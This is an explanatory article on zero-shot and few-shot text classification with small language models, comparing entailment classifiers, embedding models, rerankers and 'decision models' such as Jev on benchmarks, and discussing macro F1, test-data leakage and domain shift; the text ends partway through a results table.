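# Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Text Classification with Small Models, and the Loss of Accuracy Outside the Example Domain

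## Classifying text with no labelled examples or only a few

Text classification assigns each piece of text one or more labels from a fixed list. Email programs use it to separate spam from ordinary mail, and companies use it to route customer messages to the right department. For a long time, developers usually built a classifier by collecting a large set of texts, paying people to label them, and training a model on the result. Pretrained language models have already learned a good deal about language from large amounts of ordinary text, so they can classify with few or no labelled examples. In zero-shot classification, the model gets the names or descriptions of the labels but no labelled examples of the task. In few-shot classification, it also gets a few labelled examples for each label.

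*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) names the intents of bank customers as one thing a zero-shot classifier could recognise. Suppose a bank wants to sort incoming messages into billing, technical and account queues. On the first day it has no labelled messages, so the classifier has to rely on the queue names and whatever pretraining has associated with them. A week later, staff have labelled eight messages per queue, giving the bank 24 examples to use. Then the bank buys an insurance business, and messages about premiums, claims and car accidents start arriving at the same queues. The queue names haven't changed, but all 24 examples came from banking customers. The bank wants to know how accurate its sorting is at each stage, and how much of that accuracy remains after the purchase.

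### Small models and their types

A language model is a neural network, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The network predicts hidden words or the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answers are the words already in it.

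Pretrained encoders such as BERT and the later DeBERTa turn a text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content, and don't generate text. Generative models such as GPT-3 or Qwen write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A third kind, the decision model, has existed since September 2026. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a text *s*, a question *q* and a set of options *O* from the caller, and returns a probability for every option in a single pass through the network, without generating text. Its answer is the option with the highest probability. For the bank, *s* is the customer's message, *q* is "Which team should handle this?" and *O* is the three queues.

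A decision model is usually an encoder or a generative model trained further for this one job. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) examines open versions that all start from the encoder ModernBERT and have 322 to 421 million parameters. Most of the open versions in *What Can't Jev Decide?* start from Qwen.

"Small" here means up to about 12 billion parameters. This limit is a convention. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 English datasets for zero-shot classification, uses it to include only models that are fast and cheap enough for wide deployment. Sizes within the limit still vary widely, and the largest model in the benchmark has about forty times as many parameters as a typical encoder of 300 million. GPT-3, at 175 billion, is well above the limit. Jev, the first decision model, may be too, but outsiders cannot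 check its size because its maker has not published its weights.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. It is easy to understand and can hide a complete failure on a rare class, which is why many studies report macro F1 beside it. Macro F1 starts from two quantities for each class. Precision is the share of the texts placed in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the texts belonging to the class that the classifier placed there. F1 is their harmonic mean:

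F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class with five texts counts as much as a class with five thousand.

Suppose the bank receives 100 messages, of which 60 are for billing, 35 for account and 5 for technical. Classifier A gets every billing and account message right but sends all five technical messages to the account queue. Classifier B gets all five technical messages right but sends six billing messages to account and four account messages to billing.

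| | Billing F1 | Account F1 | Technical F1 | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Classifier B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 90% |

A has higher accuracy than B but a much lower macro F1. If customers report outages through the technical queue, the bank will want B. A program that sends every message to billing would reach 60% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.25. Researchers call this the majority baseline, and a classifier that cannot beat it is of little use.

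Macro F1 also has a weakness, since one error in a rare class can change it sharply. If B misfiled one of the five technical messages, its accuracy would fall by one point and its macro F1 by about four. The two measures also differ on real benchmarks. In Aarab's tests, a large BERT encoder with no further training averaged 0.40 in accuracy and 0.30 in macro F1.

### What "zero-shot" and "few-shot" mean

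Researchers use "zero-shot" in two senses, and scores under one are hard to compare with scores under the other. In the older sense, the classifier must assign labels that were absent from its training data. The bank might train a classifier on labelled billing and technical messages, then use it to recognise account messages as well. Yin and colleagues call this the restrictive definition. When they trained BERT on five of the ten topics in a collection of Yahoo questions, it reached 72.6% accuracy on questions from those five topics and 44.3% on questions from the other five.

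In the newer sense, "zero-shot" means that the model has not seen the *dataset* in training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image classifier CLIP, uses the term this way and notes that in computer vision it usually referred to unseen categories of object. Most recent work on text also uses the newer sense. Aarab counts a result as zero-shot if nobody used labelled examples from the benchmark's tasks to train the model or to choose it.

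If a sentiment model is trained on shop reviews and tested on film reviews, the result is zero-shot in the dataset sense because the film reviews are new to the model, even though it has already trained on thousands of examples labelled "positive" or "negative". Yin and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition that allows no labelled data for the labels in question, which would exclude this model. Unless otherwise stated, "zero-shot" below has the dataset sense.

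Few-shot classification needs a similar distinction, because there are two quite different things the bank can do with its 24 labelled messages. It can fine-tune, which means training the model further on them and so changing its weights. Or it can write them into the prompt, ahead of each new message, and leave the weights alone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reserved "few-shot" for the second of these. They typically placed 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit, and wrote that fine-tuning usually took thousands of examples or more. Today people also speak of few-shot fine-tuning, with as few examples as the bank has. (To confuse matters further, some earlier authors had called prompts with examples "zero-shot", on the ground that no weights changed.)

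Brown and colleagues saw a risk in fine-tuning that is relevant to the insurance purchase. A model trained on a narrow set of examples may learn accidental patterns in them and then do badly elsewhere. If seven of the bank's eight technical messages mention its mobile app, the model may learn that "app" means technical. Brown and colleagues expected prompts to carry less of this risk, but said they did not know whether a model learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or only recognises one it had already seen in pretraining.

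### When test data leaks into pretraining

That second possibility is a problem for every zero-shot score, since pretraining text and benchmarks both come largely from the web. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In test data contamination, the pretraining text contains the test items with their labels. In task contamination, it contains training examples for the same task, so the test is no longer zero-shot. Suppose our bank picks a model by its score on banking77, a public collection of short customer messages in 77 categories that forms part of Aarab's benchmark. If those messages and their labels were in the pretraining text, the score may partly reflect memorized answers. The bank's own messages have never been on the web, so the bank should expect a lower score on them.

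Since GPT-3, researchers have disputed how much this leakage matters in practice. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove benchmark items from the training data, but a bug left some in, so they measured the effect on scores instead. They flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. On a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half the items, yet scores mostly changed little when they counted only the unflagged ones. This is partly because a test item's text can leak without its answer. On three reading-comprehension sets with over 90% of items flagged, every overlap they inspected involved only the passage, not the questions or answers.

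Li and Flanigan ran 12 models on 16 classification datasets and split the 192 pairings into 136 where the dataset was older than the model's training data and 56 where it was newer. Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without examples in the prompt. On tasks the models could not have seen examples of in training, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. The accuracy of a fine-tuned model showed no relation to a dataset's release year, so the newer datasets were not simply harder.

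This is good evidence that something other than skill was raising the older scores. The evidence linking the increase to particular leaked examples is less convincing. Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model with extra training on instructions, gained 14.6 points over LLaMA on a film-review dataset with eight examples found in Alpaca's training data, but 24.2 points on another dataset with none found. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, so the finding that they barely beat the baseline on clean tasks may not apply to current ones.

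Test sets still leak into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave public base models, which have only been pretrained, a few solved benchmark questions and a new one to answer. After answering, some of the models went on to produce other questions from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers. This is hard to explain unless the test set was in the training data. The researchers propose a corrected score that counts each detected leaked item as wrong. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) covers a task closer to the bank's, recognising the intent of spoken requests. Zero-shot scores were so close to the maximum that the researchers suspect leaked test data, though a high score alone is weaker evidence than word-for-word reproduction of a test set.

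Aarab checked the published descriptions of each model's training data and avoided models that list the benchmark's datasets as training targets, but undocumented overlap remains possible. Azizi and colleagues ruled out leaks by generating support tickets from templates and computing the right answer from each ticket's attributes, but these tickets are more uniform than those real customers write. For the bank, a few hundred of its own messages, labelled and kept aside for testing, would be a better guide than either study.

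### Three ways a new domain can differ

A domain is a kind of text, such as film reviews, bank messages or court rulings. The source domain is the one the labelled examples come from, and the target domain is the one the texts to be classified come from. Domain shift is any difference between the two. A zero-shot classifier has no labelled examples of the task, but its target domain can still differ greatly from the data used to build it.

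The texts themselves may differ in vocabulary and length. Insurance customers write about excesses and write-offs, which do not appear in the bank's 24 examples, and a description of a car accident is longer than a question about a card fee. Texts within a single domain can differ too. Aarab's benchmark has two sets of film reviews with the same two labels, and the average review is 26 tokens long in one and 293 in the other.

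The frequency of each class can also change. Technical messages made up 5% of the bank's messages, but they might make up 30% of the insurer's if its claims website is unreliable. When only the frequencies change and the texts within each class stay alike, this is called prevalence shift. In practice, the texts usually change too. In the emotion data that Yin and colleagues used for testing, disgust is the label of 50 of the 10,480 tweets (under 0.5%) and 400 of the 2,100 descriptions of emotional events (19%). The wording also differs between the two sources, because people don't write tweets the way they describe events for a researcher.

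A change in what the labels mean is the hardest to notice. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a website about the model, describes a support ticket in which a customer complains that a third payout in a week has bounced with an error code. The request defined billing as covering payments and payouts, and technical as covering bugs, outages and error messages. Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97. That seems right, but another company might send anything with an error code to its engineers, and there the same answer would be wrong, even though the ticket and the queue names were the same. Similarly, if the insurer files claim payouts under "account" where the bank files payments under "billing", some of the bank's 24 examples will steer the model towards the wrong label, and collecting more messages from banking customers will not fix that.

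### A short history

For decades, text classifiers made no use of what a label meant. The standard classifier counted how often each word occurred in a text, a representation called a bag of words, and learned from labelled examples which words pointed to which class. Renaming the class "billing" to "class 2" would not have changed its results. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, still starts with a bag-of-words classifier as a baseline, but notes that it cannot tell "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog". Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, objected to treating labels as "atomic identifiers". They built a "dataless" classifier, which matched documents to label names through the Wikipedia articles that contain their words. On ten two-way choices between newsgroups, it reached 85.29% with no labelled examples,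 against 71.71% for a conventional classifier trained on ten examples. However, they had expanded the newsgroup names by hand, and the conventional classifier reached 92.41% with a hundred examples. In 2019 Yin and colleagues turned each label into a sentence, such as "this text is about sports", and had a BERT encoder judge whether the sentence followed from the text. A year later Brown and colleagues showed that a large generative model could perform a task from instructions and examples in its prompt. Decision models arrived on 14 September 2026, when Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns typed answers with probabilities and cannot write text. Open versions followed within days. Raschka was more impressed with Jev than he had expected, but he doubts that it will beat a special-purpose classifier on a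 narrow, well-defined problem.

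## How a small model assigns labels without examples

To sort the bank's first messages, a zero-shot classifier scores how well each message fits each queue name, then picks the queue with the highest score. For example, if a customer writes "I was charged twice for the same transfer," the classifier scores that message against every queue name. Five kinds of model do this in different ways, and decision models reuse their parts.

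### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier starts as an encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa. Its developers then train it on pairs of sentences that people have marked to show whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These pairs were not collected for classifying bank messages, but they suit Yin and colleagues' method, which uses the text as the first sentence (the premise) and turns each label into a second sentence (the hypothesis).

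The bank would run the classifier three times, pairing the message with "This message is about billing", then with the same sentence about account matters and about technical matters. Both sentences go through the network together, so each word of the message can affect how the network represents each word of the hypothesis. A model that takes in a pair this way is a cross-encoder. Each pass produces a raw score for entailment, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

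p(label *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose the logits are 2.1 for billing, 0.3 for account and −1.0 for technical. Their exponentials are 8.17, 1.35 and 0.37, which add up to 9.88. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.04, so the model labels the message as billing.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If all three were 5.1 lower, at −3.0, −4.8 and −6.1, the probabilities would be the same, even though every hypothesis would now have a low entailment score. A question about branch opening hours could therefore get a probability of 0.83 for billing. To catch messages that belong in no queue, the bank would have to check each entailment score before the softmax. It could also compare the entailment and contradiction scores for each label separately, which would let one message have two labels.

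The drawback is that the model must run once for each label. *GLiNER2* (2025) reports that a DeBERTa entailment classifier on an ordinary processor took 1.7 seconds with 5 labels, 3.4 with 10 and 6.8 with 20. At that rate, assigning one message to one of the 77 categories in banking77 would take about 26 seconds.

### Embedding models

An embedding model maps each text to one vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The bank embeds the message and the three labels, then compares the message's vector *t* with each label's vector *c* by cosine similarity:

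cos(*t*, *c*) = (*t* · *c*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*c*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The message's vector is (3, 4), and the label vectors are (4, 3) for billing, (5, 0) for account and (−4, 3) for technical. Each vector has length 5, so the similarities are 24/25, 15/25 and 0/25, or 0.96, 0.60 and 0, and the model assigns the billing label.

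These scores are not probabilities. A softmax converts them to 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, but multiplying the scores by 10 first gives 0.97, 0.03 and almost 0. The top label stays the same, but its apparent confidence doubles because of a number the developer chose. Researchers usually divide by a number instead, called the temperature. Someone has to fit that number on labelled data before the probabilities mean much.

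The label vectors don't depend on the message, so the bank can compute them once and reuse them. Sorting 10,000 messages into 77 categories takes 10,077 passes, while an entailment classifier needs 770,000. But computing the label vectors in advance also limits how far the words of the text and the label can interact, as *SCX Router* (2026) notes. The message's vector is the same whether the labels are teams or levels of anger, so it has to hold the information needed for any label. *GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) adds that embedding methods struggle with logical conditions. "The app is fine, it's the fee I object to" mentions both an app and a fee, and its vector may end up close to the wrong queue.

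Cosine similarity also needs a model trained for it. Pretraining alone does not teach BERT to place a text near its label, which may help explain the model's low scores in Aarab's tests.

### Rerankers

Search engines often work in two stages. A fast method finds perhaps a hundred documents, and a reranker then scores each one more thoroughly against the query. To classify a text, the reranker treats it as the query and each label as a document. Some rerankers are encoders with a final layer that outputs a relevance score. Others, such as Qwen3-Reranker, are generative models prompted with a yes-or-no question about relevance, and the score is the probability of "yes".

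An encoder reranker's computation is almost the same as an entailment classifier's. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, gives a formula that fits both:

p(*oᵢ* | *c*, *O*) = exp(*w* · *h*(*c*, *oᵢ*) / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*w* · *h*(*c*, *oⱼ*) / *T*)

Here *c* is the text, *O* is the set of options, *w* holds the weights of the final layer, and *T* is the temperature. The encoder computes the vector *h*(*c*, *oᵢ*) from the text and one option. The two kinds of model differ in whether the encoder is trained to detect entailment or relevance. Relevance may suit topic labels better, since a complaint about a double charge is relevant to billing without strictly implying anything about it. That might help explain why a reranker came first in Aarab's benchmark.

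Beskorovainyi infers from the formula that reordering the options cannot change the result, because no option's score depends on any other, and that the probabilities for a shorter list follow exactly from the scores already computed. If the bank closed its technical queue, the probability of billing would rise to 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.35), or 0.86, without running the model again. The odds between billing and account stay the same whatever other queues the bank adds or removes. The drawback is that the model cannot interpret "account" more narrowly when there is a separate queue for billing.

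### Encoders that read all the labels in one pass

GLiClass, the model that Stepanov and colleagues introduced, does allow labels to affect each other. Its input is a single sequence containing the text and all the labels, with a special marker before each label. After one pass, the program extracts a vector *t* for the text and a vector *cₖ* for each label, either from a single token or by averaging over several. It then scores each label by a dot product divided by a temperature *τ*, or with a small extra network *g* that takes both vectors:

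*sₖ* = (*t* · *cₖ*) / *τ*  or  *sₖ* = *g*(*t*, *cₖ*)

The dot product resembles the comparison in an embedding model, but here the model processes the message and all the labels together in one pass. Each label's vector depends on the message and the other labels, so the program cannot compute it in advance.

Adding labels makes GLiClass's input sequence longer but doesn't add passes through the model. When Stepanov and colleagues increased the number of labels from 1 to 128 on a GPU, the base-sized GLiClass model slowed from 49.4 texts a second to 45.9, while an entailment classifier built on a DeBERTa encoder of similar size slowed from 24.6 to 0.5. In the *GLiNER2* timings on a CPU, GLiClass took about 0.14 seconds with either 5 or 20 labels.

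But when Stepanov and colleagues inspected the network's attention, they found that the link between a marker and the words of its label weakened as the number of labels grew. With many labels and a short text, the representation of the text also got worse. Banking77 has 77 labels and messages averaging 13 tokens, and the smallest GLiClass model scored an F1 of only 0.03 on it. The larger versions did far better, so the many labels and short messages alone don't explain the failure.

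Another design avoids repeated passes by processing all the labels at once, but it blocks attention between them, so the model cannot compare them directly. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) describes an earlier encoder of this kind, UniMC, which puts a marker before every label.

### Generative models without any generated text

Before writing each token, a generative model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For classification, the first of these computations can be enough. The prompt contains the message and a lettered list (A for billing, B for account, C for technical) and stops where the answer should begin. The program takes the logits of the three letters, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and applies the softmax:

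p(option *i*) = exp(*z* of letter *i*) / Σⱼ exp(*z* of letter *j*)

Aarab scored generative models by the probability of each answer token, so the answer is always one of the options and the program doesn't have to interpret generated text.

Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary can hide the fact that every label has a low probability. Suppose the model gives A 3%, B 1% and C 1%, and the other 95% to words such as "The" that would open a sentence. The softmax rescales the letters to 60%, 20% and 20%, which looks like a moderate preference for billing. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of early research on decision models, cites earlier evidence that first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer the same model would have written. If the model would have written just a letter, the two methods must give the same label, because the most likely token overall is also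 the most likely of the letters. Zhou and colleagues, in a study covered by the audit, found that reading the letter probabilities changed the result only where the written answer would have been invalid.

The program can also score the label names. If a name has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities, so the score for "direct debit" is the probability of "direct" times the probability of "debit" after "direct". Longer names tend to score lower, and so do names with common synonyms, because any probability the model gives to "payments" doesn't count toward "billing". Scoring letters instead avoids both problems, but the model has to connect each letter with its option, and the smallest models may not be able to. In Stekel's tests, Gemma-3-1B did little better than guessing when scored by letter, though Stekel left out the chat format used in the model's training.

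### Cost and label order compared

| Method | Passes per text with *n* labels | Can label order change the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | *n* | No |
| Reranker | *n* | No |
| Embedding model | 1, after *n* passes done once for the labels | No |
| Encoder that reads all labels together | 1 | Usually |
| Generative model with lettered options | 1 | Yes |

Passes differ in length, so counting tokens gives a fairer comparison than counting passes. If the text has *m* tokens and each of the *n* labels has *k*, scoring the labels one by one processes *n*(*m* + *k*) tokens, while reading them together processes *m* + *nk*. For a 100-token message and 77 labels of 5 tokens each, the totals are 8,085 and 485 tokens. For the bank's three queues, they are 315 and 115, a difference that hardly matters.

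In practice the difference in time can be smaller, because a graphics processor handles many short sequences at once. Stekel timed two encoders with the same architecture and 32 million parameters, one scoring options separately and the other scoring them together. On a data-centre processor, the median request took between 10 and 11 milliseconds with either. The mean was 59.0 milliseconds for separate scoring and 13.7 for joint scoring, because a few long requests with many options took much longer. On 16 threads of an ordinary processor, the mean was 3.7 seconds for separate scoring and 0.14 seconds for joint scoring. A bank with three queues could use either method, but one sorting long complaints into 77 categories on cheap hardware would want to score the labels together.

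Generative models can also save computation. In most of them, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the text comes before the labels, the network's internal results for the text are the same whatever labels follow, so the program can store and reuse them. For this reason, the model in *SCX Router* puts a scorer like GLiClass's on top of a Qwen model. It chooses which language model should handle a request, so it can process a long conversation once and reuse the results when the list of candidate models changes.

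The last column of the table depends on whether a network reads the labels separately or together. A network that reads one label at a time has no information about their order. When the labels share a sequence, each label's position affects the resulting vectors. Developers often shuffle the options during training to weaken this effect. Stekel did so, and reordering the options still changed 12 to 23% of the answers from the encoders that read them together. In the same test, an entailment classifier changed 2% of its answers, perhaps because of rounding differences when scores were close. However, Set-Encoder, a search reranker that Stekel cites, lets candidates affect one another and still gives the same result in any order.

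### Decision models

Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the three kinds of question Jev accepts. A Choice asks which of several named options applies. A Noul, short for Bernoulli, asks for the probability that a statement is true. A Score asks where the text falls on a scale whose levels the caller has described. In one request, the bank could ask which team should handle the message, whether the customer wants a refund and how urgent the matter is, and it would get back only numbers.

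Ordinary software then acts on the numbers. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk, gives a customer support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund. The company's own code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

Tang and Zheng define a decision model as one that returns probabilities over the caller's options and can answer several questions about one text, each without access to the other answers. The probabilities are the model's output, which software can rank by or compare with a threshold. Entailment classifiers and GLiClass already accepted labels at request time, and researchers had been reading label probabilities from language models for years. Based on what outsiders can observe, Tang and Zheng conclude that decision models mainly package existing ideas.

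TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026, at $0.042 per million input tokens with no charge for output. It advertises response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and allows up to 255 options per question. For long lists, TypeSafe describes a procedure that scores each option independently and then chooses one, but none of the 28 papers in Tang and Zheng's audit had tested this procedure. The company calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward used in training.

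Outside testers found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, which is coarse for labels that apply to fewer than one text in a hundred. In one outside test, repeating identical requests changed 4 of 510 labels. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", so it is best used as a comparison for open models known to be small, such as Laya (421 million parameters), Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B.

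The open models compute their scores in several ways. Nimble-9B, a version of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, uses the probabilities of option letters and adds no new layers. Laya, an encoder, reads all the options together, with a marker at each one, and scores the vector at each marker. Open-Jev, another encoder, averages the vectors across an option's name and definition. (Tang and Zheng use the name Open-Jev for a model built on DeBERTa, while *Chinese-Jev* (2026) lists an Open-Jev built on Qwen.) Beskorovainyi's Ru-Jev, a Russian-language model with 307 million parameters, scores one option per pass, as a reranker does, so the order of the options doesn't affect the scores.

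### Whether the special readout adds accuracy

The last step in each of these designs, the readout, turns the network's internal vectors into one score per option. If a specialised readout made decisions more accurate, the bank would have a reason to prefer a decision model over an ordinary language model whose answer is read from its scores for the option letters. To test whether it does, researchers have to change only the readout and keep the underlying network and its training the same.

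Tang and Zheng read 28 early papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, of which 27 evaluated a model. Of those 27, 21 did not include ordinary label probabilities for comparison. In any of these 21 that compared Jev or a similar model with other models, the other models had to write out their answers, so any difference could have come from the model, its training or having to write out the answers.

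The five studies that examined ordinary label probabilities give little support to the specialised readout. Yu and Yao matched the network, data and training budget, and got an accuracy of 0.761 with both the specialised and the ordinary readout. Ren and colleagues tested scam-call detection and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen scam call scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model fine-tuned to write its answer, then read through label probabilities, reached 0.950. A matched decision model reached 0.972 and an ensemble of three reached 0.974, but the difference between the ensemble and the ordinary readout was not statistically significant. Ibrahim and Zaki compared open decision systems on social-science texts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with no decision training, read through its option letters, had the highest median macro F1.

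This research took nine days, and much of it was hurried. In November, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) ran a more careful test, reported in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*. They trained five readouts on the same small network, Qwen3-0.6B, using the same 15 English datasets and choosing the learning rate for each new readout in the same way. They then measured accuracy on held-out questions from those datasets and on five other datasets that none of the models had trained on.

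| Readout | Added parameters | Accuracy, familiar collections | Accuracy, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter probabilities, as in Nimble | 0 | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Relearned letter scores, as in Decision 3.0 | 0.26 million | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Cosine between question and option | 0.53 million | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Small network over each option's last token, as in Decision 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.05 million | 82.0% | 76.5% |
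| Several layers over all questions and options, as in Clef | 27.3 million | 81.9% | 76.1% |

The five readouts differ in accuracy by at most 0.7 points on the familiar collections. The largest has about 52 times as many added parameters as the cosine readout and takes twice as long to run, but is no more accurate. But replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter network with the 4-billion-parameter one raised the cosine readout's accuracy by about 4 points on familiar collections and 11 on new ones.

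The ordinary letters did best on the new collections, but their whole lead over the cosine readout came from Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, where they scored 76.1% against 66.3%. When Rastogi and Saravia replaced the capital letters in the prompt with symbols, the score fell to 59.3%. The network had evidently learned in pretraining to answer exam questions with capital letters, so the Belebele result doesn't show that letters are better for sorting bank messages. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the published margins of error cover only the choice of test questions, so a gap of a point or two on the new collections could be due to chance in training.

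Stekel's experiment is the main evidence that how a model processes its options can affect accuracy. With roughly equal training, encoders of 32 million parameters did better when they scored options separately than when they processed them together. The advantage was 2.8 points on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. It appeared only when the encoder had started as a reranker, already trained on pairs of one query and one document. Stekel found no clear difference when the encoder started without that training. The advantage was also not significant on external tasks that shared no data with the training set.

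Rastogi and Saravia tried their cosine readout on Qwen3-Embedding, a version of the network already trained to compare texts by cosine similarity, and it was no more accurate than the general version. Their results don't support the idea that a readout helps when it matches what the network learned earlier.

Readouts may differ more in how much the option names influence them. Sun and colleagues, whose work Tang and Zheng's audit also covers, tested this with options named "yes" and "no". Open-Jev, which averages over the option's name and definition, flipped 19.5% of its answers, while Laya, which scores a single marker, flipped 76.9%. The two use different encoders, so the averaging may explain only part of the gap.

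## How accurate zero-shot classification is, and how label wording changes it

The most accurate model in Aarab's benchmark, BTZSC, averages a macro F1 of 0.72 with no labelled examples. The smallest generative model averages 0.28, no better than a BERT encoder not trained to match texts with labels. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model, and about as much on what the user wants to sort the texts by.

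### The BTZSC benchmark

BTZSC tests 38 models on 22 English datasets: eleven on topics, six on sentiment, three on intents and two on emotions. Aarab turned each label into a short sentence, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", and gave every model the same sentences. This keeps the comparison fair, though some models might do better with different wording. The scores below are macro F1, and each dataset counts equally in the average.

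| Model | Kind | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Generative | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | Generative | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| GTE-large | Embedding | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Reranker | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
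| DeBERTa-v3-large | Entailment | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generative | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-270m | Generative | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

At least one model of each kind scores around 0.9 on sentiment, but no model scores above 0.51 on emotion. The number of labels explains part of the difference. Five of the six sentiment datasets have only two labels, so a random guess is right half the time, while the emotion datasets have 6 and 32.

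The averages also depend on the mix of datasets. Half are topic datasets, and several of these only cover whether a post is toxic or offensive. If the four tasks counted equally, Mistral-Nemo and the much smaller GTE-large would tie at 0.59, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B would still be first at 0.69. The intent column is the best guide for the bank, which is sorting messages by what customers want. In that column, GTE-large beats Mistral-Nemo by 13 points. Even this is a rough guide, because the standard deviation of scores across datasets is 0.19 for the best reranker and 0.28 for the best entailment classifier.

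Models of similar size can score very differently. Qwen3-4B scores 0.65, while Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini both score 0.43. Aarab attributes the gap to the quality of the base models and of their instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But Llama's 0.46 on sentiment is about what guessing would give, which seems too low for a model that can discuss a film sensibly. A strong bias towards one answer token would produce a score like this even if the model could tell a good review from a bad one.

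The benefit of size within a model family depends on the kind of model. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the Qwen3 reranker's score by 11 points and the Qwen3 embedding model's by one. Large entailment classifiers beat their base-sized versions by 3.5 points on average. Embedding models level off at around 0.60 to 0.62, but they offer the best combination of accuracy and speed, so a bank with many messages to classify might still choose one.

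### What has changed since 2024

*Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) tested 72 generative models with 77 million to 40 billion parameters on 15 datasets. Size had a clear statistical relationship with the score on only three datasets, and on two of those the larger models did worse. A model with 783 million parameters had the best score on the IMDB film reviews (0.933), and one with 163 million had the best on AG News headlines (0.734).

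These results are weaker evidence for small models than they look. The winning score on each dataset is the best from 72 models and several scoring methods, so a small model can come first by luck. The comparison also mixes model families, so a well-trained small model may be compared with a larger one that had no instruction tuning. Lepagnol and colleagues removed one family's scores on four datasets because its models had trained on them, and other families may have trained on some of the test datasets too.

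The biggest change since then is that small models do much better on tasks they used to do badly. One example is TREC, a set of questions to be sorted by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. In 2024 the best of the 72 models reached a macro F1 of 0.324 on it. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) got 87.4% accuracy from Qwen3.5-4B with no further training. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

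A small model can still match a larger one, as Lepagnol and colleagues argued. Mistral-Nemo has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but scores only two points higher on BTZSC. Very small generative models, however, no longer look competitive. Gemma-3 scores 0.28 with 270 million parameters and 0.36 with a billion, well behind embedding models and entailment classifiers with a few hundred million parameters.

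### Decision models on public datasets

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, at a cost of less than $10. They wrote one template per dataset, without examples, and fixed it before the test. They sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the answers from the probabilities of the option codes. Gemma, with 8 billion parameters, is the only one of the three models known to be small. The table shows accuracy on six of the datasets.

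| Dataset | Labels | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment of financial news) | 3 | 73.0% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
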